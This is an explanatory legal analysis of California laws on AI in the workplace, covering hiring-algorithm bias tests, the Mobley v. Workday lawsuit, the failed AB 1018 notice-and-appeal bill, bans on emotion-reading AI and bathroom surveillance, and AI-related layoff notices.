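Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised that the guidelines also apply to algorithmic tools, according to PlainStamp's *EEOC Title VII technical assistance*. The retailer's program fails the test because it advanced 20 women and would have had to advance 24 to reach 0.8.

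That doesn't make the retailer liable, partly because the gap could be due to chance. The program advanced 80 of 300 people, or about 27%. If it treated men and women alike, random variation would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Courts and statisticians often look for a probability below 5%, so this result falls just short. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, chance would be a very implausible explanation, although the ratio would still be 0.67.

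A program can also pass the four-fifths test despite a statistically significant gap. If it advanced 30% of 20,000 men and 26% of 10,000 women, the women's rate would be 87% of the men's rate, above the test's 80% threshold. With so many applicants, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Under the federal guidelines, a difference small enough to pass the test can still matter when it is statistically and practically significant, so passing doesn't protect an employer.

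A gap between men's and women's results can be lawful even if it isn't due to chance. The employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires and that the business needs it. The applicants can respond that another method would work as well with less effect on women. Suppose the retailer's program marks people down for breaks in their work history, which are more common among women who have raised children. If the retailer could drop that factor and still predict performance equally well, its defense would probably fail. The defense would be much stronger if the gap came from requiring a license that the law demands for the job.

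The ratio also doesn't measure intent. An employer that set its program to reject women would be liable for intentional discrimination even if the program selected men and women at similar rates.

State law has become more important because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to deprioritize enforcement against disparate impact. The order didn't repeal FEHA or stop applicants from suing under federal law.

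### Where does *Mobley v. Workday* stand?

The best-known test of these ideas is a federal lawsuit in the Northern District of California against Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

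Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as those employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective action under federal age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 other applicants have since joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, reasoning that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

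The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request to certify nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants." Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions" at issue, because each employer chose whether to switch on the features and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the collective.

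Workday's argument about individual employers is a serious obstacle to a class action. If one employer used the scores to reject people automatically and another ignored them, the same software could have had very different effects. According to the filings, more than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and the three disputed features came from two companies.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI, so this doesn't show whether the features disadvantaged older people. To find out, someone would have to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants, as in the retailer's case.

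The plaintiffs' expert didn't make that comparison for age. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from graduation years or work histories, but Workday would surely contest the estimates. California's four-year record rule won't solve this problem if an employer never recorded applicants' ages.

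Lin has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Few people could afford the statistical evidence for a case over one lost job.

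## What would the failed bill on automated decisions have required?

AB 1018 would have made employers tell people when software helped make an important decision about them, and explain any decision that went against them. Employers with more than 25 employees would also have had to let people correct their data and appeal the decision. In late August 2026, it was the only bill still pending that would have imposed such duties for hiring and promotion. CalMatters' *AB 1018* includes the final text, dated 28 August, and the Legislature's analyses.

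### Which decisions and software did it cover?

The bill would have applied whenever an organization used a covered system to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision, meaning one about jobs, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance or government benefits. Employment decisions included hiring, promotion, pay, schedules, performance evaluations, work assignments, discipline and dismissal.

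"Facilitate" is a much lower threshold than SB 947's standard of primary reliance. A recruiter who gave a program's score some weight, along with the résumé and an interview, would still have triggered the notice requirement.

The bill defined an automated decision system almost exactly as SB 947 did, except that it excluded spreadsheets by name. It covered a system only if the system profiled people, meaning that it took in someone's personal information and produced a score, classification or recommendation about that person. Generative AI was exempt unless it was "intended or advertised" for such profiling. A recruiter who pasted 50 résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the best ten might therefore have had no duties to the applicants under the bill. The bill didn't specify whether the chatbot maker's intention or the employer's counted.

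The bill also exempted systems used solely for advertisements, so it would not have covered software that shows cashier jobs mainly to women. The Civil Rights Council lists such software among its examples of discrimination.

Most of the duties depended on an "adverse outcome." The term meant a decision that denied or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity, their selection for it or their pay, or that gave them materially worse terms than similar people. A rejection or a refused promotion would clearly have counted, but a poor evaluation that changed neither pay nor prospects probably would not have.

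Companies that sold or licensed covered systems would have had to give employers instructions for each approved use, explain whether and how the employer could adjust the model with new data, and supply the technical information the employer needed to comply. An employer that used a system in unapproved ways would have taken on the developer's responsibilities if its decisions directly affected more than 6,000 people in three years. Those responsibilities had earlier included testing for bias, but in the final version they would have involved little beyond keeping records for an employer that used the system only for its own decisions.

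### What would a rejected applicant have received?

Suppose one of the 220 people the retailer's program rejected in the previous section had freelanced for two years, and the program recorded those years as unemployment.

Before making a final decision, the retailer would have had to tell her that it was using a covered system. It would also have had to explain how she could find out what kinds of personal characteristics the system measured and where the data came from. A general notice on its website or an automatic reply to her application would have been enough.

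Within 30 days of rejecting her, the retailer would have had to send a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, with a simple way to request more. On request, she could have learned:

- which of her characteristics the system measured, and the sources of the data
- any factors that disproportionately affected the result
- the format of the output and how the retailer used it
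- whether a person had reviewed the output or the rejection

The retailer would have had 30 business days to answer, and it could have withheld trade secrets if it told her it was doing so and gave a basis. She might have learned from the answer that the system weighed employment gaps heavily and had found one in her record.

She could then have sent proof of her freelance work and asked for a correction. If the corrected record would have changed the result, the retailer would have had to reverse the rejection "if feasible." If reversal wasn't feasible, it would have had to explain why and let her ask it to delete her data.

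She could also have appealed the rejection itself. The retailer would have had 30 business days to review a documented appeal and another 30 days to correct a decision it found to be wrong. If it denied the appeal, it would have had to explain why. The bill did not require a human to hear the appeal, so the retailer might have argued that it could run the program again.

If the retailer had used all the time allowed at each step, the process would have taken nearly five months, not counting the time she needed to write her requests. Someone else would probably have had the job by then. In April 2025 the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee conceded that an employer often can't undo a rejection once it has filled the position, but said it could deny the appeal and explain why. That answer is hard to square with the August text, which required employers to "rectify" incorrect decisions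 on appeal and made no exception for jobs already filled. The retailer might have met that requirement by considering her for the next opening, but the bill didn't define "rectify."

The final text had two other problems for applicants. The first was an exception for résumé screening. An employer wouldn't have had to send the disclosure after a rejection if the system sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications." In discrimination law, this phrase refers to a narrow defense that might, for example, allow an employer to hire only women to supervise a women's changing room. But legislators probably meant ordinary job requirements, such as a license or three years' experience. If so, the exception would have covered much of employers' résumé screening.

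The résumé exception didn't remove the right to appeal, but the applicant might never have heard of that right. The 28 August amendments moved the description of appeal rights from the notice employers had to give before a decision to the list of things a rejected applicant could request after receiving the disclosure. An employer using the exception didn't have to send that disclosure.

The second problem was that the bill didn't specify when the appeal period began. Employers would have had to offer the chance to correct data and appeal "within 30 business days." If that period began with the rejection, an applicant who received the disclosure on the 30th day would have had about eight business days left to appeal. The details needed for the appeal might have come weeks after the deadline.

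If an employer ignored her, she could not have sued under AB 1018 herself. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill, by seeking a court order and up to $25,000 per violation. Until 2030, the Attorney General would have had to give employers 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless they had broken the law knowingly or had received an earlier notice.

She could still have sued for discrimination under FEHA. The bill would have added a section to that act, Government Code 12959, making an employer's compliance with AB 1018 relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, but not conclusive. A parallel section of the Civil Code, 51.1.1, would have done the same for the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate against customers. Under the Civil Code section, a failure to comply would not by itself have created a presumption of unlawful intent. The privacy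 committee's staff called an earlier version of this language "an evidentiary truism," and it probably would have changed few cases.

### What can the same applicant obtain now?

From 1 January 2027, her rights depend mainly on whether a qualified person reviewed her application. If none did, and the state's privacy regulations apply to the retailer, she can ask what output the program produced about her. AB 1018 would have entitled her only to the "structure and format" of the outputs. But under the regulations, the retailer doesn't have to contact her after the rejection, and it may not have to offer an appeal.

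If a trained recruiter with the power to overrule the program considered an applicant's file, the regulations on automated decisions give the applicant no rights. AB 1018 would still have applied, because the program facilitated the decision.

She can file a discrimination complaint under FEHA in either case, but that may not help her, because misreading freelance work as unemployment isn't necessarily discrimination. The privacy act lets her ask a covered business to correct inaccurate data, but it doesn't require the retailer to reconsider her afterward. AB 1018 would have made the biggest difference in cases like this one, where the software makes an ordinary mistake.

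### How did the bill shrink?

AB 1018 passed the Assembly in June 2025, then cleared the Senate's judiciary committee 11–2 and its appropriations committee 5–2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, described the decision to hold the bill over that September as a pause, "not a retreat." Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the technology industry's concerns had helped stop the bill.

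The bill that returned on 21 August 2026 was much weaker, and senators weakened it again a week later:

| Provision | September 2025 | 21 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of bias and accuracy by developers | Every year | None | None |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | None |
| Disclosure after a decision | Every decision, within 5 days | Adverse outcomes, within 30 days | Same deadline, but most details only on request |
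| Correction and appeal | Every decision | Adverse outcomes | Adverse outcomes, at employers with more than 25 employees |
| Enforcement | Attorney General, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner | Same | Attorney General only, with time to fix violations |

The assessments would have required developers to document whether a tool was likely to disadvantage a protected group, whether that effect was necessary and whether they had considered alternatives. Without them, AB 1018 dealt with notice and appeals and no longer required anyone to look for bias before using a system.

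Some descriptions of the bill were out of date. GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, a tracker page dated 1 September 2026, still listed impact assessments as a requirement 11 days after senators had deleted them.

### Who supported the final version, and who opposed it?

TechEquity Action, an advocacy group that works on technology and economic fairness, sponsored the bill, which in California means it led the outside campaign for it. The Senate's analysis of 24 August also lists the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU California) as a sponsor, but the analysis of 30 August lists it only as a supporter. Neither explains the change. Between the two analyses, senators removed the Labor Commissioner's power to enforce the bill and exempted smaller employers from appeals, changes that a union had reason to dislike.

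The sponsors argued that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know that software shaped it or what data the software used. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supporters thought the bill was especially necessary because the federal government had retreated from regulating AI. They cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated Black patients' needs.

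These examples are a better argument for bias testing than for appeals. A rejected borrower who sees only her own file can't tell that a model treats Black applicants worse as a group. In their letter in the 30 August analysis, supporters still praised the bill for requiring developers and users to test for discrimination before using a tool, although that requirement had been removed nine days earlier. Their argument for notice and correction still applied to the final text.

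In April 2025, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to drop the bill's third-party audits, make the Attorney General the only enforcer, and delete the opt-out, notice and appeal provisions. By 28 August 2026, the bill no longer included the audits or the opt-out, and only the Attorney General could enforce it, but the Chamber still opposed it.

In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), written after the first round of August amendments, the Orange County Business Council called the changes "meaningful improvements." It still objected that businesses would face another set of duties on top of existing privacy, employment and consumer law, and that different rules in each state would raise costs. The bill partly addressed the first objection by letting organizations use existing notices when another law already required something substantially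 similar, but it could do little about differences between states' rules.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected to the 28 August text itself. It listed the work that would remain: identifying covered systems, deciding which outcomes counted as adverse, sending notices, setting up appeals and training staff. Appeals are probably the most serious concern. The retailer could email all 220 rejected applicants at almost no cost, but each appeal would take up staff time, and people who wanted the job would have good reason to file one. The group also complained that the bill didn't define "natural person," but this objection is weak because lawyers routinely use the term to mean a human being, not a company.

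Public agencies also worried about cost. The Senate's 30 August analysis repeated estimates that the bill would cost local governments up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the University of California's health systems about $42 million upfront plus $24 million a year. Those figures overstated the cost of the final text because they included audits it no longer required. The analysis also repeated a warning that courts might lose their pretrial risk assessment tools, although senators had removed criminal justice decisions from the bill on 21 August.

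### Why did the Senate not vote?

California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. Because the bill was amended on 28 August, the Senate couldn't vote on it until 31 August, the last day of the session, and the Assembly would have had to accept the changes that same day. The lack of time doesn't explain why nobody called for a vote, and neither LegiScan's *Legislative Research* nor the California Hospital Association's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan, D-San Ramon)* gives a reason.

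The bill may have lacked the 21 votes it needed, or its supporters may have expected a veto. The lists of opponents offer slight evidence of trouble, because opposition within government was still growing when the bill needed votes. The University of California, Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, were already on the official list of 22 August. By 30 August, the state Department of Insurance and Contra Costa and Ventura counties had joined them. The California Bankers Association, California Life Sciences and the payments company Fiserv had dropped off, perhaps because the late amendments satisfied them.

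### AB 1898

AB 1898, the advance-notice bill that died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in May 2026, would also have required employers to compile and disclose an annual inventory of their workplace AI tools. The inventory could have made SB 947 easier to enforce, because employees who don't know that a scoring system exists are unlikely to ask whether a manager relied on it to dismiss them. It would not have shown an employee how a tool affected a particular decision.

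## What do the other three laws require on monitoring and on layoffs caused by AI?

The other three laws cover emotion-reading AI (AB 1883), bathroom surveillance (AB 1331) and layoff notices (SB 951). All three take effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators narrowed each heavily before passing it.

### AB 1883: emotions and neural data

The ban is in Labor Code section 1581. The signed text on GovBuddy bars employers from using AI-based surveillance tools on employees for two purposes:

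- recognizing an individual's emotional state, or making inferences or predictions about it
- collecting neural data

SB 947 mainly regulates decisions, but AB 1883 bans the use of emotion readings itself, so a company that used them only for coaching, and never disciplined anyone, would still break the law. AB 1883 makes no exception for employees who consent. It covers private and public employers, including the University of California, which must comply with SB 947 only if its regents agree. A narrow exemption applies to some aviation, space and defense work where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

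The law doesn't define "emotional state." The term clearly covers anger and happiness and probably covers stress, but it is less clear whether it covers attention. Webcam software that tracks employees' eyes to check whether they are looking at the screen arguably measures what they are doing, while software that labels them "bored" also makes a judgment about how they feel.

"Neural data" means information from measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system, such as readings from a brainwave headset. The definition excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so a pulse reading from a smartwatch probably doesn't count. But using AI to estimate someone's anxiety from that pulse would raise a problem under the emotion ban. A wristband that picks up the electrical signals controlling the hand is harder to classify, because those signals travel through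 the peripheral nerves but the band measures them at the muscle.

### Can a call center still score empathy?

Call centers are the best-known market for emotion-reading software. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, told legislators that software from Verint (formerly Cogito) monitored call center workers for MetLife and Humana to make sure they sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received reports on which workers the software prompted most often, according to the federation's letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its April analysis.

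An insurer's software might give each agent an empathy score out of 100. AB 1883 could allow or prohibit this, depending on how the software calculates the score.

The law forbids using software to infer an agent's emotional state, for example by judging from her voice that she is irritated and marking her down. Checking the transcript for an apology and counting how often she interrupted the caller is probably lawful because it measures her conduct, even if the result is labeled "empathy" on the dashboard.

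The hardest case is a tool that scores how warm the agent sounds. The insurer could reasonably argue that the score describes a performance, since agents are paid to sound cheerful whatever they feel. That argument would be difficult to make if the vendor advertised the product as emotion recognition.

Software that detects a customer's anger is probably lawful if it analyzes only the customer's voice. The statute refers to "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a customer's, but it applies only if the employer uses the AI "on employees." The insurer would have a weaker argument if the customer's anger lowered the agent's score.

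A supervisor can still listen to recorded calls and tell the agent to sound warmer, because the law bans only the use of AI for this purpose.

An earlier version of the bill would have banned AI tools "capable of" reading emotions. The amendment history on CalMatters shows that senators deleted those words, and LegiScan's *CA AB1883* dates the change to 21 August. The insurer can now buy software with an emotion-reading feature if it leaves the feature off. This spares employers from replacing ordinary products, but it makes violations harder to detect. An agent may know which product the company bought but not which features it uses, and AB 1883 doesn't require the company to tell her.

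AB 1883's ban covers only employees, not job applicants. It therefore does not apply to software that rates candidates' facial expressions in video interviews, although a candidate could challenge discriminatory results under FEHA.

### What does the safety clause allow?

Section 1581(b) still allows employers to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" the tool doesn't do what the ban describes. This could mean that safety uses are exempt from the ban, or only that safety tools are lawful if they don't read emotions or collect neural data.

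The difference matters for devices such as the SmartCap, a band that estimates mine workers' fatigue from their brainwaves. It collects neural data to prevent accidents, so a mining company may use it under the first reading but not under the second.

The clause's history supports the first reading. In April, the bill permitted safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences from emotions or neural data. Senators deleted that condition on 2 July, and the official digest of the July version described safety uses as exempt. The August digest no longer mentioned safety, but the clause stayed the same. A court would probably allow an employer to use the SmartCap to prevent accidents, but an employer that also used the readings to rank miners' concentration would have a much weaker case.

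### What did legislators remove?

The April version of AB 1883 also forbade employers to draw inferences from an employee's gait, infer a worker's protected status (such as religion or disability), or identify who was taking part in protected activity, such as organizing a union. It allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices and controlling access to secure areas. In May, legislators narrowed this rule to a ban on using facial recognition to make inferences about workers for discipline or dismissal. On 2 July they removed all these provisions and limited the bill to emotions and neural data. On 13 August they removed independent contractors from the bill.

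SB 947 restores part of what AB 1883 lost. From July 2027, using software that infers a disability from the way an employee walks could violate SB 947's ban on inferring protected status. But neither law stops an employer from using facial recognition to record who arrived late. If the system mistakes one employee for another, SB 947 requires the employer to check the result only when the employer relies on it primarily for discipline or dismissal.

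Employers' objections explain some of the cuts. A coalition of business groups, including TechNet, pointed out that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, so the ban on identifying protected activity might have made ordinary cameras unlawful. That was a fair criticism of the wording but a weaker reason to drop the whole provision, because legislators could have limited it to software designed to find organizers.

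### How well can software read emotions?

The committee's staff called the practices in the April bill "scientifically questionable" and said it "remains an open question" whether the tools work as advertised.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer an emotion from the expression alone. The same person may scowl from anger or from concentration, and expressions vary between cultures and situations. More capable AI can't fully solve this, because a model may identify a scowl perfectly and still misjudge its cause, though information about the situation could improve its guess.

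Voices seem somewhat more informative. In *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (2003), Juslin and Laukka combined results from 104 studies of speech and found that listeners identified emotions well above chance. But most of those studies used actors trying to convey a particular emotion. Call center agents are supposed to hide irritation from callers, so we can learn little from these results about whether software could detect it.

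Bias is another concern. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled to the same degree. Newer programs may do better. But the people who label the training data can pass on their own biases, and an employer can't easily check the labels because nobody has an objective record of what each employee felt.

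Supporters of AB 1883 have argued for it on privacy grounds as well as accuracy. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the committee that what people silently think and how they feel on a given day "are literally what privacy is made of." On that view, a tool that read emotions perfectly would be worse than an unreliable one because it would reveal more.

### The European Union's ban

The EU has had a similar ban since 2 February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems for these purposes and to employers that use them.

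The European Commission's nonbinding guidelines extend the EU's ban to job candidates, whom AB 1883 leaves out, but limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates. AB 1883 has no such limit, so a program that reads employees' chat messages and flags who seems angry could be unlawful in California but allowed in the EU. The laws largely agree on empathy scores. The Commission lists among prohibited uses a call center's tracking of its employees' anger through voice recognition, but says that tracking customers' emotions is not prohibited.

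The AI Act is clearer about safety and fatigue. Its recitals classify fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so a camera that detects a drowsy truck driver doesn't need an exception. In California, the trucking company would have to make the same argument without statutory text to support it, or rely on the ambiguous safety clause.

### AB 1331: bathrooms

AB 1331 forbids employers from using surveillance tools to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms without a court order. Employees may also leave tracking devices outside. California Labor Code section 435 already barred employers from making audio or video recordings in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms, so AB 1331 mainly adds protection against location trackers, wearable sensors and similar devices.

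The signed text on GovBuddy has several exceptions:

- Employees who must by law remain available during meal or rest breaks have no right to leave their devices behind.
- An employer doesn't violate the law if an employee voluntarily takes a device into the bathroom.
- An employer may require a badge or personal alarm for identification, safety or access to a locked bathroom, if the device doesn't detect or record audio or video and has no AI built in.
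- An employer may check surveillance tools "for the one-time entry and exit" of bathrooms.

The last exception is badly worded. It may still let a warehouse log when each employee enters and leaves the bathroom and add up the time they spend there, which is one of the main things employees object to. In July 2025, the bill explicitly prohibited collecting data on how often workers used bathrooms, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, but the signed text doesn't include that explicit prohibition.

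Leaving a device outside may not help much either. Amazon workers have told federal labor officials that the company uses their handheld scanners to measure "time off task," including bathroom visits. A scanner left outside the bathroom would still show that nobody was scanning. AB 1331 doesn't prevent the employer from counting those minutes, although other laws on rest breaks and disability might limit how the employer uses them.

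The bill began as a much broader limit on surveillance. According to the digests on CalMatters, its first version covered private, off-duty areas and required employers to disable surveillance tools during off-duty hours. By July 2025, it covered bathrooms, locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias. By August 2026, it covered only bathrooms. An employer can therefore still use location badges to see who sits together in the cafeteria, unless another law forbids it.

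### SB 951: layoffs caused by automation

SB 951 adds information to a notice that employers already have to send under Cal-WARN. Cal-WARN applies to industrial or commercial sites that have employed at least 75 people at some point in the previous 12 months. The employer must give 60 days' written notice to the affected employees, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) and local officials before closing the site, moving it at least 100 miles or laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that SB 951 leaves the thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged.

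The new duty applies if AI or other automated technology that replaces or automates jobs caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part." According to the signed text on GovBuddy, the notice must then include:

- the statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top
- the number of layoffs substantially due to automation, with their occupations and work locations
- the job functions that the technology will take over
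- the specific category or type of technology

EDD must publish summaries of these notices on its website, along with a quarterly statewide summary. It must also report to the Legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The law lists four possible topics for that report, including hiring trends and recommendations for a public notice when companies stop hiring for an occupation because of AI. But EDD has to cover only "one or more" of them, so a summary of existing research would technically be enough.

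SB 947 starts in July 2027. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) mistakenly gives that date for SB 951.

### A worked example

A claims-processing office with 300 employees lays off 60 of them within 30 days. It lays off 35 data-entry clerks because software takes over their work, and the other 25 people because a client left.

The office must send a Cal-WARN notice because it is laying off more than 50 people. Automation accounts for 35 of the 60 layoffs, or 58%, which is surely a substantial part. The office must therefore use the new heading and report the 35 automation-related layoffs, the clerks' occupation and location, the data-entry work they did, and the type of software replacing them. It doesn't have to name the product or its vendor. All 60 people receive the notice, including the 25 whose jobs the software didn't affect.

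If software had replaced only six of the 60, the office could argue that automation was not a substantial cause of the mass layoff, since SB 951 gives no percentage. SB 951 is also unclear about how it applies when AI makes the remaining clerks faster, so that the office needs fewer of them. The software has then arguably automated part of each job without replacing any position, and the office might describe the layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting.

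Now suppose the office lays off only 45 people, including the same 35 clerks. It doesn't have to send a Cal-WARN notice, so it doesn't have to disclose the automation to anyone. The same would be true if software had replaced all 45. The office could lay off another 45 people two months later without sending a notice, because Cal-WARN counts layoffs within 30 days. Federal law wouldn't require notice either, since it covers layoffs on this scale only when they affect at least 33% of a site's full-time staff, and 90 people are 30% of the office's 300.

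Cal-WARN also excludes employees who have worked for the employer for less than six of the previous 12 months. If 11 of the original 60 were excluded for this reason, only 49 layoffs would count, and the office would owe no notice.

### How did SB 951 change?

The early drafts would have covered both rounds of layoffs under the lower threshold described in Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings*. An early draft also gave displaced workers a right of first bid, meaning first claim on other jobs with the same employer.

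The draft of 22 June 2026 would have covered neither, because it required notice only if automation alone caused at least 50 layoffs (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

| | Early drafts | 22 June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days (existing Cal-WARN period) |
| Minimum number of layoffs | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 | 50 |
| Role of automation | "In whole or primarily," in the version Ogletree Deakins described | Whole cause | Whole cause or substantial part |
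| First bid on other jobs | Yes | At employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Notice when hiring stops because of AI | Yes | Yes, to EDD | No, only a state report |
| 60 layoffs, 35 due to software | Automation notice | Ordinary Cal-WARN notice only | Cal-WARN notice with automation details |
| 45 layoffs, 35 due to software | Automation notice | None | None |

The June draft also covered public employers and counted independent contractors. On 1 July, the Assembly's privacy committee and Reyes agreed to move the layoff rules into Cal-WARN, so the rules no longer include either group. A county that replaces 60 clerks with software therefore has no duty under SB 951.

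The committee also changed "in whole" to "in whole or in substantial part," largely because of an opponent's argument. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, had complained that a sole cause was "nearly impossible to establish," since companies usually have several reasons for a layoff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in its analysis and proposed the new wording, which brought more layoffs under the bill.

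The duty to report hiring halts lasted longer. It was still in the bill on 13 August, though the California Hospital Association noted that amendments had limited it to contractors and large employers. The signed law replaced it with EDD's report. This leaves a large gap in the data, because a company can shrink its staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If the claims office cut its clerks this way over two years, the reduction would never appear in EDD's summaries.

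### What has New York's question revealed?

New York has asked employers a similar question since March 2025, through a checkbox on its layoff form for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. The state then asks employers that check it whether AI or another technology was responsible, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. New York's notice rules also cover some layoffs that are too small for California's. They can apply to as few as 25 full-time employees if those employees make up a third of the site's workforce (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

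The National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and that none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

However, Giella cited figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, showing that US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all announced cuts.

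These numbers don't prove that New York employers filled in the form falsely. Challenger's count is national, and much of the increase may have come after the first year of New York filings. Some companies may also exaggerate AI's role in public. In a Resume.org survey that the privacy committee cited, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." An executive might credit AI when talking to investors but leave the box blank on a government form, where an inaccurate answer could cause legal trouble. Still, automation probably contributed to at least some of the layoffs at the 160 companies.

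New York's experience also suggests that California may not have solved the problem by dropping the "in whole" standard. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group told legislators that no New York notice had attributed layoffs "solely" to AI. But employers only had to check a box on New York's form if technology contributed to the layoffs, and they still didn't check it, even though that standard is lower than California's "substantial part."

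California's version may produce somewhat better results because the duty is in a statute and an employer must describe the jobs and the technology. Those details would also make a disclosure more useful than a checked box. But the employer still decides whether automation was a substantial cause, and it has an incentive to say no because a "yes" puts an embarrassing heading on a public notice. SB 951 doesn't direct EDD to verify the answer, so if the first quarterly summaries show no displacement, that will be poor evidence that none occurred.

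Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in their layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI or other technological change. In late August, New York legislators urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The bill would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce and business practices, so the state would no longer have to rely on companies to attribute particular layoffs to AI.

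## Who enforces the new laws, and what does a violation cost?

Public prosecutors and the Labor Commissioner, the state official who investigates Labor Code violations, can enforce SB 947, AB 1883 and AB 1331. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500, although damages could raise the total. None of the three laws expressly lets employees sue, but an older California statute probably lets them seek some of the penalties on the state's behalf. SB 951 relies on the existing remedies in Cal-WARN.

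| | SB 947 | AB 1883 | AB 1331 | SB 951 (Cal-WARN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $500 per violation | Up to $500 per violation | Up to $500 per violation | Up to $500 per day |
| Punitive damages | Yes, in suits by officials | Yes, in suits by officials | Yes, in suits by officials | Not mentioned |
| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its own ban on retaliation | Yes | No | No | No |
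| Express right for employees to sue | No | No | No | Yes, if the employer fails to give notice |
| Exemption for union contracts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exemption for aircraft and defense work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### What can the Commissioner and prosecutors do?

Under the signed text of SB 947, the Commissioner "may" investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or file a lawsuit. The bill's successive digests on CalMatters show that it required the Commissioner to enforce it until the August amendments, so the office can now turn cases down. An employer that disputes a citation can ask for a hearing.

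Public prosecutors include the Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 180* (2025). Justia's *CA Labor Code § 181* (2025) sets out their powers. Local prosecutors can generally act only on violations in their own area, and must give the state's labor standards division 14 days' notice before they sue. Any money prosecutors recover goes first to workers who are owed wages, damages or penalties, and the rest goes to the state. If prosecutors win, the court must make the employer pay their legal fees. An employee's arbitration agreement doesn't stop them, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *AB 594 Authorizes a Public Prosecutor to Enforce Certain Labor Code Violations*.

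Section 181 expires on 1 January 2029. Unless the Legislature extends it, prosecutors will have only 18 months to file cases under SB 947, which starts in July 2027. Some prosecutors could still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

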